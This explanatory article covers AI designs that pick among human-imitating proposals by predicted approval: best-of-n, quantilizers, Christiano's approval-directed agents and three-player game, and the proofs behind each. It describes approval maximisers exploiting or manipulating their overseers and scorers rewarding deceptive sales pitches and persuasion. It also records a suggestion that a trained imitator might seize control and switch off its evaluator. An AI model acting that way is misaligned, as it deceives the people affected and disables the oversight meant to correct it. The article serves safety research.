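# Choosing among human-like proposals by predicted approval

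## What does choosing among human-like proposals mean?

Some AI systems choose what to do in two steps. First, a model that imitates people produces several candidate actions, such as drafts of a letter. Then a second model estimates how much a particular person would approve of each candidate, and the system carries out the one with the highest estimate. AI safety researchers developed such designs in the 2010s, hoping to keep most of the safety of imitation while gaining some of the power of searching for whatever people would rate best. Engineers now use a closely related method to pick the best of several answers from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

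The design sits between two simpler ones, and most of its promise and its trouble comes from one or the other of them.

### Imitating people and maximising their approval

An imitator does what a person would probably do. If a food bank needs a letter asking past donors for money before the winter, an imitator that has learned from twenty years of the staff's letters predicts what a staff member would write and uses that prediction as its letter.

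AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a "copycat" in his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*. A copycat is attractive because it only does things its user would do, so it won't plot to seize power unless the user would do so in its position. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one.

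This reasoning depends on the imitation being good, and Christiano's essay gives an example of how imitation can go wrong. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. It can copy the person's failures almost perfectly but can't copy the quick successes at all, so by many natural measures of closeness, its best imitation is to fail every time. The robot's owner wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

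The more familiar complaint is that imitation limits capability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that imitators typically beat people by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants that imitation has many safety benefits, but argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise past the people in the training data. The food bank would benefit from getting letters at any hour and at almost no cost, but could expect them to be only about as good as its staff's.

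An approval maximiser instead searches for the action its overseer would rate highest. The overseer is the person or group whose approval the system should earn, here the food bank's director. The search doesn't have to stay near any letter a human has written. The hope is that people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced, so a search guided by the director's judgement might find a letter better than anything in the files.

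The same freedom creates the risk. The director would rate some possible letters very highly for bad reasons, such as a moving story about a family that doesn't exist. In principle, some texts would even manipulate the director into approving, and a thorough enough search will find them.

The 2026 essay *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* describes two further difficulties (IDA is one proposed way of training such systems). A capable system might need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than any human could supply, so a learned model has to replace the overseer, and its judgments can differ from the real person's. The overseer's competence also limits the system. If the system is considering an idea in nanotechnology that the overseer has never heard of, even a faithful model of the overseer can't evaluate it usefully.

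### A proposer and a judge

The hybrid gives each design one job. The imitator proposes and the approval model judges.

The proposer, the model that generates the candidates, is technically called the base policy. In machine learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In the original proposals, the base policy imitates human behaviour. Each time the food bank's system draws from it, it gets a new letter. Ordinary letters come up often and strange ones rarely, in roughly the same proportions as if the staff had written them.

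The judge gives each candidate a score, its predicted approval, which is a learned model's estimate of how the overseer would judge the candidate. Suppose the director has rated a few hundred old letters from 1 to 10. A model fitted to those ratings can score a new letter in a fraction of a second, without the director having to read it.

Machine-learning papers call this score the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, meaning how good a candidate is by the standard the score should track. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the latter the "true" or "gold" reward. For the letter, true quality might be the money it brings in over the years from donors who still trust the charity. Predicted approval can differ from true quality because the model mispredicts what the director would approve or because the director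 misjudges the letter. A better model of the director corrects only the first kind of mistake.

An action can cause harm that the score does not register. El and Zou (2025) produced an example with sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two language models, Llama and Qwen, wrote pitches from real product descriptions, with instructions to stay truthful. Simulated customers picked the pitches they preferred, and El and Zou then trained each model on the winners. The customers judged only the pitches, so a false claim could win a sale without penalty. After training, Llama won about 56% of contests against its earlier self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen's win rate hardly changed, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. These increases are small, and they come from training on winning pitches rather than from choosing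 a winner at the moment of use.

The system also needs a rule for turning scores into a choice. The most common is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes it as perhaps the simplest strategy. Other rules select less strongly for high scores. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the base policy's actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likened this to a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Threshold acceptance takes any candidate whose score meets a fixed minimum.

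Selection pressure is how strongly a rule favours high scores. In best-of-n, it grows with n. At n = 1 there is no selection, and the system is a pure imitator. As n grows, the system behaves increasingly like an approval maximiser, but it can only return something the base policy proposed. If no member of staff would ever write a certain letter, and the imitation is exact, no amount of selection will produce it.

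Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built something close to the fundraising case, with chatbots that tried to change people's minds on political issues. At each turn the system drew at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a learned scoring model predicted would be most persuasive. This selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average with open-source models, but only about 0.6 points with commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too alike, which would leave the scoring model less to choose from. Across the study, the prompting and training methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The scoring model predicted changes of belief, so it could rate a reply with an invented statistic as highly as one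 with a real statistic.

### One bad letter in 10,000

The danger is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the food bank's problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 letters from the base policy falsely promises that an anonymous donor will double every gift that arrives by Friday. Perhaps a tired employee would very occasionally write this, and the base policy has learned to do so at the same rate. The director has always rated letters about matched gifts highly, and the scoring model has no access to the charity's accounts, so this letter gets the highest predicted approval. Sending it would deceive donors and damage the charity.

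Because this letter outscores every other, best-of-n returns it whenever it turns up among the candidates at all. A single draw avoids it with probability 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999. If the draws are independent, n of them all avoid it with probability 0.9999^n. The chance that the system sends the harmful letter is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

The chance of getting at least one such letter is 0.01% with one draw, about 1% with best-of-100, and about 63% with best-of-10,000. The last figure is below 100% because 10,000 draws contain one such letter only on average. Some batches contain two or more, and about 37% contain none.

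The table lists this chance next to a rough measure of the benefit of selection, which is the returned letter's average rank by predicted approval among all the letters the base policy could write. For best-of-n, that average is n/(n + 1) of the way up the ranking.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance of sending the harmful letter | Average percentile of the returned letter, by predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
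| 1 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.9 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.9 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 99.99 |

Going from one candidate to ten moves the typical chosen letter from the middle of the pile to the top tenth, and the risk stays tiny. Going from 100 to 10,000 moves it up by less than one percentile, while the risk rises from 1% to 63%. Percentiles understate the gain in some tasks. For example, the best letter in 10,000 might raise ten times as much money as the best in 100. That could justify the larger pool if the judge could tell that letter from a fraudulent one, but it scores the fraudulent one even higher.

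The harm in this example depends on where the judge ranks the bad letter. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given candidate when no two scores are equal. It is the share of draws that score at or below the candidate, raised to the power n, minus the share that score strictly below it, raised to the same power. For the top-scoring letter this is 1^n − 0.9999^n, the formula above. For an equally rare harmful letter in the middle of the ranking, best-of-10 gives 0.5001^10 − 0.5^10, or about 0.0002%, roughly a fiftieth of its chance under plain imitation. Selection therefore makes the system safer against any harm that the judge scores poorly, and more dangerous only when the judge mistakenly scores a harmful letter highly.

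Among many proposals, the one with the highest predicted approval is disproportionately likely to have a prediction that is too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

Such errors are also easy to miss beforehand. If the food bank's staff checked the proposer by reading 1,000 letters from the base policy, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They could then switch on best-of-10,000 and send the false promise more often than not. Wahi points out more generally that errors that are rare under ordinary sampling are underrepresented when people validate the judge, and that selection can then make them common.

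Wahi also works through an invented case in which selection first helps and then harms. There are five possible outputs. The most common is worthless and the third most common is very good, while the two rarest are poor but have the highest scores. One draw has an expected true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, the formula gives a peak of 0.68 at eight candidates. Expected quality then falls to 0.29 by 100 candidates, slightly worse than no selection, and continues towards 0.10, the quality of the top-scoring output. Predicted approval rises throughout. Yu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the accuracy of a real language model on school mathematics problems.

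Drawing more candidates can also improve average results while letting through more dangerous candidates that the checker doesn't recognise. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm draw candidate movements, which a checker with deliberately introduced errors then scored. Over 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that the robot finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. (With a perfect checker it reached 49.8%.) But in one test on 40 of the tasks, where the system could choose only among movements that the checker predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

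Anyone who builds such a system has to decide how many candidates to draw, usually without knowing how often the base policy proposes something harmful or how highly the judge will score harmful proposals. The right number depends on how much of the imitator's safety the system loses, and how much capability it gains, as selection pressure grows.

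## Where did the idea come from?

The earliest proposals for combining imitation with approval used a game with three players. They came from Paul Christiano, who from about 2014 published a series of essays on how to build safe AI systems. The idea of drawing a batch of candidates and ranking them came from a separate line of work, which tried to stop a powerful system from doing anything too unusual. The two lines met in 2015, in a short exchange of comments.

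### Approval-directed agents

Christiano started with approval alone. *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano offered an alternative to goal-directed systems, which choose actions for their consequences. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best. Christiano accepted that the less able of the two would limit how good the decisions could be, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them.

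That limit is looser than it sounds, because Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after thinking for a few hours, so Hugh doesn't have to spend that time. The imagined Hugh could also have assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. He could rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of well-judged steps might add up to a system much smarter than he is.

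The essay describes several ways for Arthur to arrive at the ratings. If Arthur contained a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, Arthur could ask it what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would give each action. In the hardest case, Arthur has only examples of past ratings and has to extrapolate from them. This case is closest to the scoring models that engineers now fit to people's judgements. Christiano thought it promising, but he was less comfortable with it and wouldn't have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

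Even an honest and well-informed Hugh can rate badly. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can correct this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If he would give an unnecessary detour 0.995, its expected rating rises to about 0.995, and Arthur takes the detour.

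Christiano's main argument for approval was that it would fail gracefully. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its user and resist correction. By contrast, if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes listless, and Hugh will probably notice. But Christiano also conceded that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and exploit mistakes in his ratings. He suggested applying approval to Arthur's internal reasoning too, so that Arthur carries out only the steps Hugh would endorse, which presumably exclude searching for those mistakes. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent system that way.

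### Meeting halfway

Training a system to imitate people doesn't reward it for finding such blind spots, so Christiano wanted to use imitation as well. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he wrote that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to be able to fool the user, while imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person would do. He expected real systems to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, so they might be able to manipulate a user they couldn't yet imitate. Approval would then reward the manipulation, and imitation might fail, as with the block-stacking robot, whose closest match to its owner was to drop the blocks every time.

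Whether such a period will come is open to dispute. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post from 2019, asks whether many fast copies of an imitated group of people could keep the world safe from dangerous AI. One commenter argued that dangerous systems would probably arrive first, because many tasks need little or no detailed knowledge of people, whereas an imitator has to reproduce even their irrelevant quirks. The poster replied that a system would have to model how people reason strategically and how to deceive them to take over the world, so it would need much of the same knowledge. This only partly answers the objection, because a manipulator has to find only one weakness in its user, while a safe imitator has to be right about nearly everything that matters.

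Christiano's proposal borrows from generative adversarial networks, then a new technique. One network produces fake data, such as images, and another tries to tell it from real data, so that each improves by competing with the other. In Christiano's version, the person being imitated also helps the imitator.

The players are Hugh, Arthur and a second AI system called Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt some task, such as writing a clear explanation of a topic, and Eva guesses which attempt came from which. Hugh must always succeed at the task, but otherwise tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Arthur, who isn't told what the task is, tries only to make its work look like Hugh's.

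Arthur still learns the task, because Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Hugh never fails, so Eva can identify Arthur by any failure.

The block-stacking robot shows how the extra cooperation helps. Hugh stacks faster than Arthur can, so Eva learns to recognize Hugh by his speed. Hugh isn't allowed to drop the blocks, but he can slow down. Once he does, Arthur's best way of passing for Hugh is to stack the blocks too.

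*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, describes a similar case in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. Eva adopts the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then spends its effort chasing stars and scores badly, although it could have matched the human's score by other means. Under Christiano's scheme, the human finds out what Eva has learned, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring points in other ways. Eva then has to learn a new rule, and the process repeats. Eva should train against every strategy Arthur has tried so far, because if it only answers the latest one, the two can cycle through the same strategies and rules forever.

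The game settles when one of the players is stuck. Eva may no longer be able to tell the other two apart, in which case Arthur has learned the task. Otherwise, either Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. More exactly, the scheme fails at a task if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two groups, one with no method Arthur can learn and the other with no method Hugh can learn. Walking and crawling are two such groups. If Hugh could learn to crawl, the groups would no longer meet this condition, and Arthur could learn to move by copying him.

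Christiano concluded that if the scheme can't teach Arthur a task, then Arthur probably can't do that task in a human-like way at all. Suppose Arthur keeps failing. Hugh always succeeds and Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two players apart. Her rule for doing so sorts every successful method into one of two groups, and if either player could use a method from the other's group, he would have done so to fool her.

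The safety argument is that Arthur and Eva care only about Eva's guesses. Neither gains anything from a persuasive document or a rich owner, so neither has a reason to devise a dangerous plan to produce one. Only Hugh tries to bring about a result in the world, when he decides how to do the task.

Eva adds some protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise an action as catastrophic, it will take the action as a sign of Arthur's work. Arthur then has a reason to avoid such actions, and the system's operators can also refuse to carry out any action that Eva attributes to Arthur. This works only for harms that Eva can recognise, so an action whose harm neither Eva nor anyone else would notice passes as easily as a harmless one.

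Playing the full game for every decision would take too much work, so Christiano proposed playing it rarely. Arthur proposes an action, and most of the time the system takes it. Occasionally, at random or when another system flags a possible mistake, the system pauses before acting. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal, questions Eva about how it will judge, and writes an action that he hopes will look like Arthur's. Eva then guesses who proposed each action. Arthur gains a point if Eva is wrong and loses one if Eva is right. Arthur can't tell in advance which decisions will be checked, so it has to choose every action as if it will be checked.

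Despite the shared purpose, this is a discrimination game, not best-of-n. It doesn't draw a batch of candidates or score them by predicted approval. Arthur gains nothing extra from an action that Hugh would like much better than Hugh's own, and loses if the action looks unlike Hugh's. Hugh's preferences influence Arthur through the example Hugh sets. The closest thing to selection is the rule that discards actions attributed to Arthur, which doesn't favour impressive actions.

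The poster of *Just Imitate Humans?* thought the scheme might combine the worst of imitation and approval, or at least do no better than imitation. The same comment suggested that Arthur would have an incentive to seize control and switch Eva off, but largely withdrew the point for existing adversarial networks, where the generator receives corrections from the discriminator but has no model of it. The poster also rejected the block-stacking argument, replying that a good enough statistical predictor with enough data will learn all the human behavior it is able to learn, and that asking for more amounts to wishing for a safe general intelligence. That reply is fair for a learner that only needs more data. But if a robot can't move its arm any faster, Hugh's cooperation helps it in a way that more data doesn't.

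### Giving reasons along with actions

Hugh can also make himself easier to imitate by explaining what he is doing. *Imitation and justification* illustrates this with Go, a board game in which players surround each other's stones. A machine that learns from moves alone may take a long time to learn why a stone on the far side of the board matters. Often the stone is a "ladder breaker", which would rescue a group of stones from a particular kind of chase. In most games the chase never happens, because both players can see how it would end. In Christiano's scheme, the human gives a short reason with each move, and the machine learns to produce both. When it plays, it generates a move and a reason, then discards the reason.

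The reasons should speed up learning, and they help people find mistakes. If the machine plays badly because it treats a living group of stones as dead, its explanation may include that error. An evaluator like Eva can also use the explanation to mark down a complicated action that doesn't serve any purpose a human would claim to have. One weakness is that training rewards the machine for reasons that resemble a human's, whether or not they had anything to do with how it chose the move.

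Christiano extended the idea to an argument between two systems, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an action and defends it, and Bob criticises the defence. Nobody declares a winner, and each system is trained only to behave as a human would in its role. Sometimes a human takes one of the roles. If the humans argue to win, the evaluator can learn to treat losing as a sign of a machine, so the machines learn to argue well too. After training, Alice only proposes an action, and Bob is not used.

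Christiano thought this design kept most of the advantages of approval, with minimal risk of "perverse instantiation", where a system satisfies the letter of an instruction in a way nobody wanted. The main difficulty, which he had already encountered with the robot, was that imitating a person who solves a problem can be harder than solving the problem. He wasn't sure that a helpful human could always compensate for this.

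### From burritos to quantilizers

The other line of work began with the question of how to get something useful but not too strange from a very capable machine. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, used burritos as her example in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. A machine learns a probability distribution over burritos from the exact arrangement of atoms in many human-made ones. It then draws a new design from that distribution and has a nanofactory assemble it. If the distribution is accurate, the result should be about as safe as an ordinary burrito.

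When the factory can't make every design, the obvious solution of sampling until a printable one comes up can be dangerous. If the only printable burritos happen to contain hostile nanomachines, this procedure is certain to produce one of them, however rare they were in the original distribution.

Taylor proposed measuring the danger in "bits of unnaturalness". The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which any burrito's probability has grown. If one design in 1,024 is printable, each printable design becomes 1,024 times likelier, which is 10 bits. The expected harm of any kind can then be at most 1,024 times what it was under the original distribution. Taylor acknowledged that the measure is crude. Every new method of making burritos produces arrangements of atoms that were very unlikely under the old methods, so a strict limit might stop the machine from making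 any burritos.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar idea with a stranger setup in *The AI, the best human advisor*. He imagined a sealed box containing an AI and a whole brain emulation (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain). A message comes out, and nobody outside can be sure which of them wrote it. The AI's overriding aim is to have so little effect that even a far more intelligent investigator, decades later, couldn't tell whether it had ever been switched on. If this were its only aim, the AI would write just what the emulation would have written, so it would be no more useful than the emulation.

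Armstrong told the AI to minimise every clue that it had written the message, except for the owners' success. Suppose the owners want to make ten million dollars within a year. Given three weeks to think, the emulation has perhaps a 0.1% chance of finding advice that works, while the AI is almost certain to find some. If the owners do get rich, that is strong evidence, about 1,000 to 1, that the AI wrote the message. Since the AI disregards this evidence, its best plan is to give advice that the person might really have given with a lot of luck.

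This is close to asking the person about 1,000 times and keeping the one answer that works, except that the AI predicts which answer will work instead of trying them all. Armstrong hoped such a system would always give the best advice a human could give. He also thought designers should avoid goals that the person would achieve less than about once in 10,000 tries, because odd things start to happen at such low probabilities.

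Readers quickly saw that the idea was general. One suggested dropping the brain emulation and training the AI on human writing, so that it would maximise the chance that its output came from a human, given that the output solved the problem. Another pointed out that lowering the 0.1% gives more effective advice but raises the chance of a plan with terrible side effects, such as one that crashes the market and sets the owner up to profit. The food bank faces the same choice when it decides how many letters to draw.

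Taylor combined these ideas in the quantilizer later in 2015. A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, whereas the burrito machine keeps whatever is printable. When MIRI announced her paper that November, it wrote that picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the base policy.

Christiano asked how anyone would build a quantilizer. He could see no practical algorithm that would sample from the right distribution in general, and no normal way to train one, since the designers don't know the harms they are guarding against. Someone, apparently Taylor, replied that if q is not too small, you can draw a number of samples from the base policy and rank them by expected utility. Engineers now use this draw-and-rank method with language models. Finding a sample in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws on average, so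 the top 1% takes about 100 and the top millionth about a million.

For cases where drawing that many samples would be impractical, the reply suggested an adversarial game like the one in Christiano's own post on mimicry. One system acts, and another bets, at fixed odds, that the action came from the AI and not from the base policy. The odds set how far the AI may stray from the base policy. Suppose each source is equally likely, and the second system wins 1 if it is right but loses 100 if it is wrong. It can then profit only from an action that the AI takes more than 100 times as often as the base policy would, so an AI that gives it no profitable bets stays within the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Christiano answered that this was closer to what he had in mind. He was thinking of cases where drawing 1/q samples would be too slow and the AI would really have to search.

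### Imitating an assisted person, or pleasing one

Researchers faced the choice between imitation and approval again when they tried to go beyond the abilities of a single person. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving some of them to copies of the current model. A new model learns from this assisted person and becomes the next assistant, and the cycle repeats. In imitative amplification, the new model learns to give the answer the assisted person would give, while in approval-based amplification it learns to give the answer that person would rate most highly.

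The argument for imitation is that people know roughly what success would look like, because a perfect imitator at every stage would behave like an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. If approval replaces imitation, the humans in the tree alternate with models that maximise approval, which is a worry because people already game each other's approval all the time. The human could write an answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it comes, but reading the model's answer might still change the rating.

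Christiano and Ought, a research organisation working on amplification, nevertheless moved from imitation towards approval. Christiano's main reason was that the assisted person eventually becomes too capable for the model to copy. He later explained that this case had motivated *Against mimicry* more than any robot had. Once exact copying is impossible, the method depends on what counts as a close copy. His Arbital essay suggests using approval to fill this gap, by asking a rater to score how well the model's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. One critic suggested that the assisted person could instead simplify their work, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever the model stopped learning, which is roughly what Hugh does in the three-player game.

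Ratings might also teach a model more efficiently than an automatic measure of how far its answer is from a human's, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. William Saunders, another researcher in these discussions, thought the approval version was easier to test with human participants, but he still leaned towards imitation wherever it would work.

The same critic asked Christiano what would stop a model trained on approval from finding and exploiting flaws in its overseer's judgement. Christiano suggested two approaches, which he called tricky but perhaps helpful. One was meeting halfway. The other was to train for approval while keeping the model close to an attempted imitation of the overseer, either by using something like a quantilizer or by limiting the KL divergence from the imitation, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from it on average. But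 he thought designers would have to fix the flaws anyway, because searching through many actions for the one with the highest score is too useful for a competitive system to give up. The critic replied that such a search is safer when the overseer runs it, since the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to test.

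## How much harm can selection add?

To decide how far to search, a designer needs a limit on the harm that searching can add. Taylor's quantilizer has such a limit, which holds even for harms that nobody has thought of. The limit rests on a strong assumption. Suppose for now that the designers know the base policy exactly, meaning they know how likely the trusted source is to take any given action.

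### The quantilizer and its limit

D(a) is the probability that the base policy takes action a, and U(a) is the score of that action. A q-quantilizer goes down the list of actions from the highest score, adding up their probabilities under D until the total reaches q. It then draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to D.

An action entirely inside the group gets probability D(a)/q. The action at the boundary may fit only partly, and gets the remaining probability. Actions below the boundary get none. At q = 1 the rule is pure imitation, and as q approaches 0 it always picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy could take.

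Suppose the food bank's base policy can write only five letters:

| Letter | Score | Base policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promise to double every gift | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| True story about one family | 9 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 99% |
| List of what each gift buys | 8 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Plain appeal | 6 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Last year's letter with a new date | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
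| *Average score* | | *5.75* | *8.50* | *9.01* |

At q = 0.1, the false promise and the family story each become ten times likelier, while the list, which only half fits, becomes five times likelier. This multiple is the density ratio, Q(a)/D(a), where Q(a) is the action's probability after selection. For a quantilizer it can never exceed 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

The limit on harm follows in one step. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

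Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the right side is the base policy's average hidden cost multiplied by 1/q. The argument works for every possible c, so the designers don't have to list or measure the harms. They only need to believe that the base policy does little harm on average.

In the one-in-10,000 example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 sends the false promise with probability 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, almost exactly as often as best-of-100 does. If each false promise costs the charity $1 million in lost donations, the average cost per letter rises from $100 under the base policy to $10,000. This hundredfold increase is the most the limit allows, and it happens because all the harm lies in the top 1% of letters; if the harm were spread evenly through the ranking, the average cost would stay at $100.

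The limit gives no protection once harmful actions are common enough to fill the selected group. If 2% of the base policy's letters made the false promise, and these outscored all the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would send only letters that made the false promise.

### Why no rule with the same cap scores higher

If a rule P keeps average hidden harm within 1/q times the base policy D's for every possible harm, its density ratio P(x)/D(x) can't exceed 1/q for any action x. Suppose it did for some x, and only x caused harm, of size 1/D(x). The average harm would then be 1 under D but more than 1/q under P, which breaks the limit.

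Among all the rules that respect the cap, none has a higher average score than the quantilizer. To see this, let M be the score at the boundary and let P be any other such rule. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting M from every score leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ P(a)U(a) = Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] × [U(a) − M].

No term on the right can be negative. For actions that score above M, the quantilizer is already at the cap, so P can't give them more, and neither bracket is negative. For actions below M, the quantilizer gives them nothing, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least zero. For actions that score exactly M, the second bracket is zero. (If several actions share the boundary score, it doesn't matter how the rule divides the remaining probability among them.)

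A limit on KL divergence is weaker than this cap, because KL divergence is an average. If a policy raises an action's probability from one in ten billion under the base policy to 1%, and scales everything else down to make room, the KL divergence is only about 0.17 nats, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach 4.6. But the action, along with any harm it does, becomes 100 million times more likely.

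### An opponent who chooses where the score is wrong

A few months after the first proof, Taylor gave a second interpretation of the same rule. In this version, the score is an estimate of true quality that is wrong by at most k on average over the actions the base policy would take. An opponent sees which rule the designers have picked and then places the errors within that limit. The designers want the rule that does best against the worst placement of errors.

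This turns out to be the earlier problem again. The opponent has no reason to make any action better than its score, so every error is an overestimate, which works just like a hidden cost with an average of at most k under D. The designers' best reply is a quantilizer for some value of q, and it guarantees

average true quality ≥ average score − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.1 on the food bank's scale, where sending no letter is worth zero and a damaging letter can be worth far below zero. If the system always sends the false promise, the opponent can put all the error on that letter, making it worth 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 points less than its score. Against a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the opponent can take away at most 0.1/0.1 = 1 point on average, so the guarantee is 8.50 − 1 = 7.50. Pure imitation guarantees 5.65.

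Stronger selection soon lowers the guarantee. At q = 0.01 the average score rises to 9.01, but the opponent can take away 10 points, which leaves a guarantee of −0.99. Taylor's version lets the system decline to act, and it should do so at this value of q. The best value for these five letters is q = 0.15, which guarantees about 7.67.

Some assumption like the limit k is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explains that, without simplifying assumptions, a learning system can't distinguish a world where none of its reward signals are corrupt from one where all are consistently corrupt. The quantilizer avoids this problem by relying on the base policy. It requires only that the scores not be very wrong, on average, over the things a person would ordinarily do, so no one has to identify which scores are wrong.

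### When the score leaves out good things too

Taylor's guarantee accounts only for hidden harms. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked what happens when the score can also leave out benefits. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, true quality is the score plus an unknown "implicit reward", which covers everything the score leaves out and may be positive or negative. The designers know only that its average over human demonstrations is at least −k. The rationale is that a teacher who forgets to mention something in the instructions should still demonstrate it properly.

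If the implicit reward can never be positive, this is Taylor's problem and some quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it can be positive, but never above some ceiling b, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the most it can lose through the implicit reward grows from k/q to

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

The extra term can be large. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, allowing unscored benefits of one point raises the possible loss from 1 point to 10. This could happen if 90% of letters have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 10. The average is −0.1, as the assumption requires, but a quantilizer that selects only the bad 10% loses 10 points every time. With the extra term included, the best q for the food bank's five letters is 1, which is plain imitation.

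The answer changes if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. Suppose no letter can be more than 2 points worse than its score. Always sending the top-scoring letter then guarantees 10 − 2 = 8, and imitation still guarantees 5.65. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only 8.50 − 2 = 6.50. It never sends the plain appeal, so the opponent can give that letter an enormous hidden benefit, which keeps the average over D acceptable, and subtract the full 2 points from every letter the quantilizer does send. Since the quantilizer can lose the full 2 points anyway, sending the top-scoring letter gives a better guarantee. If the limit were 1,000 points instead of 2, imitation would be the better choice. Carey proved that in this setting the best guarantee always comes from either imitation or always sending the top-scoring letter.

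If hidden value has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule makes at least one action more common and at least one less common than under the base policy. The opponent can assign a huge harm to the first and a huge benefit to the second, balanced so that the average over D still looks fine, so there is no limit to the harm the rule can add.

Carey also used this framework to argue against a popular way of mixing imitation with optimisation, which is to choose the action with the highest weighted sum of score and human-likeness. This rule can take the system far from human behaviour because it selects the same action every time. Suppose the food bank adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each letter's probability to its score. The false promise gets 10 − 0.92 = 9.08 and the family story gets 9 − 0.30 = 8.70, so the system always sends the false promise,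 which previously went out once in 10,000 times.

A weight of 0.5 would fix this case by making the family story win, but the food bank can't know beforehand which weight is enough. When an action becomes ten times rarer, the penalty grows by a fixed amount, while the harm the action could do, for a given average harm under D, grows tenfold. With continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, each exact value has probability zero under D, so the average harm under D puts no limit on the harm of the one value the system picks. Carey wrote that, as far as he knew, every published method for combining imitation with reinforcement learning used some kind of weighted sum, and none was designed to cope with errors in the reward. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a rule that is penalized for its average divergence from D and spreads its choice over many actions. If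 the score is bounded, the density ratio under such a rule stays finite, although it can be very large.

### Do ordinary actions already do great harm?

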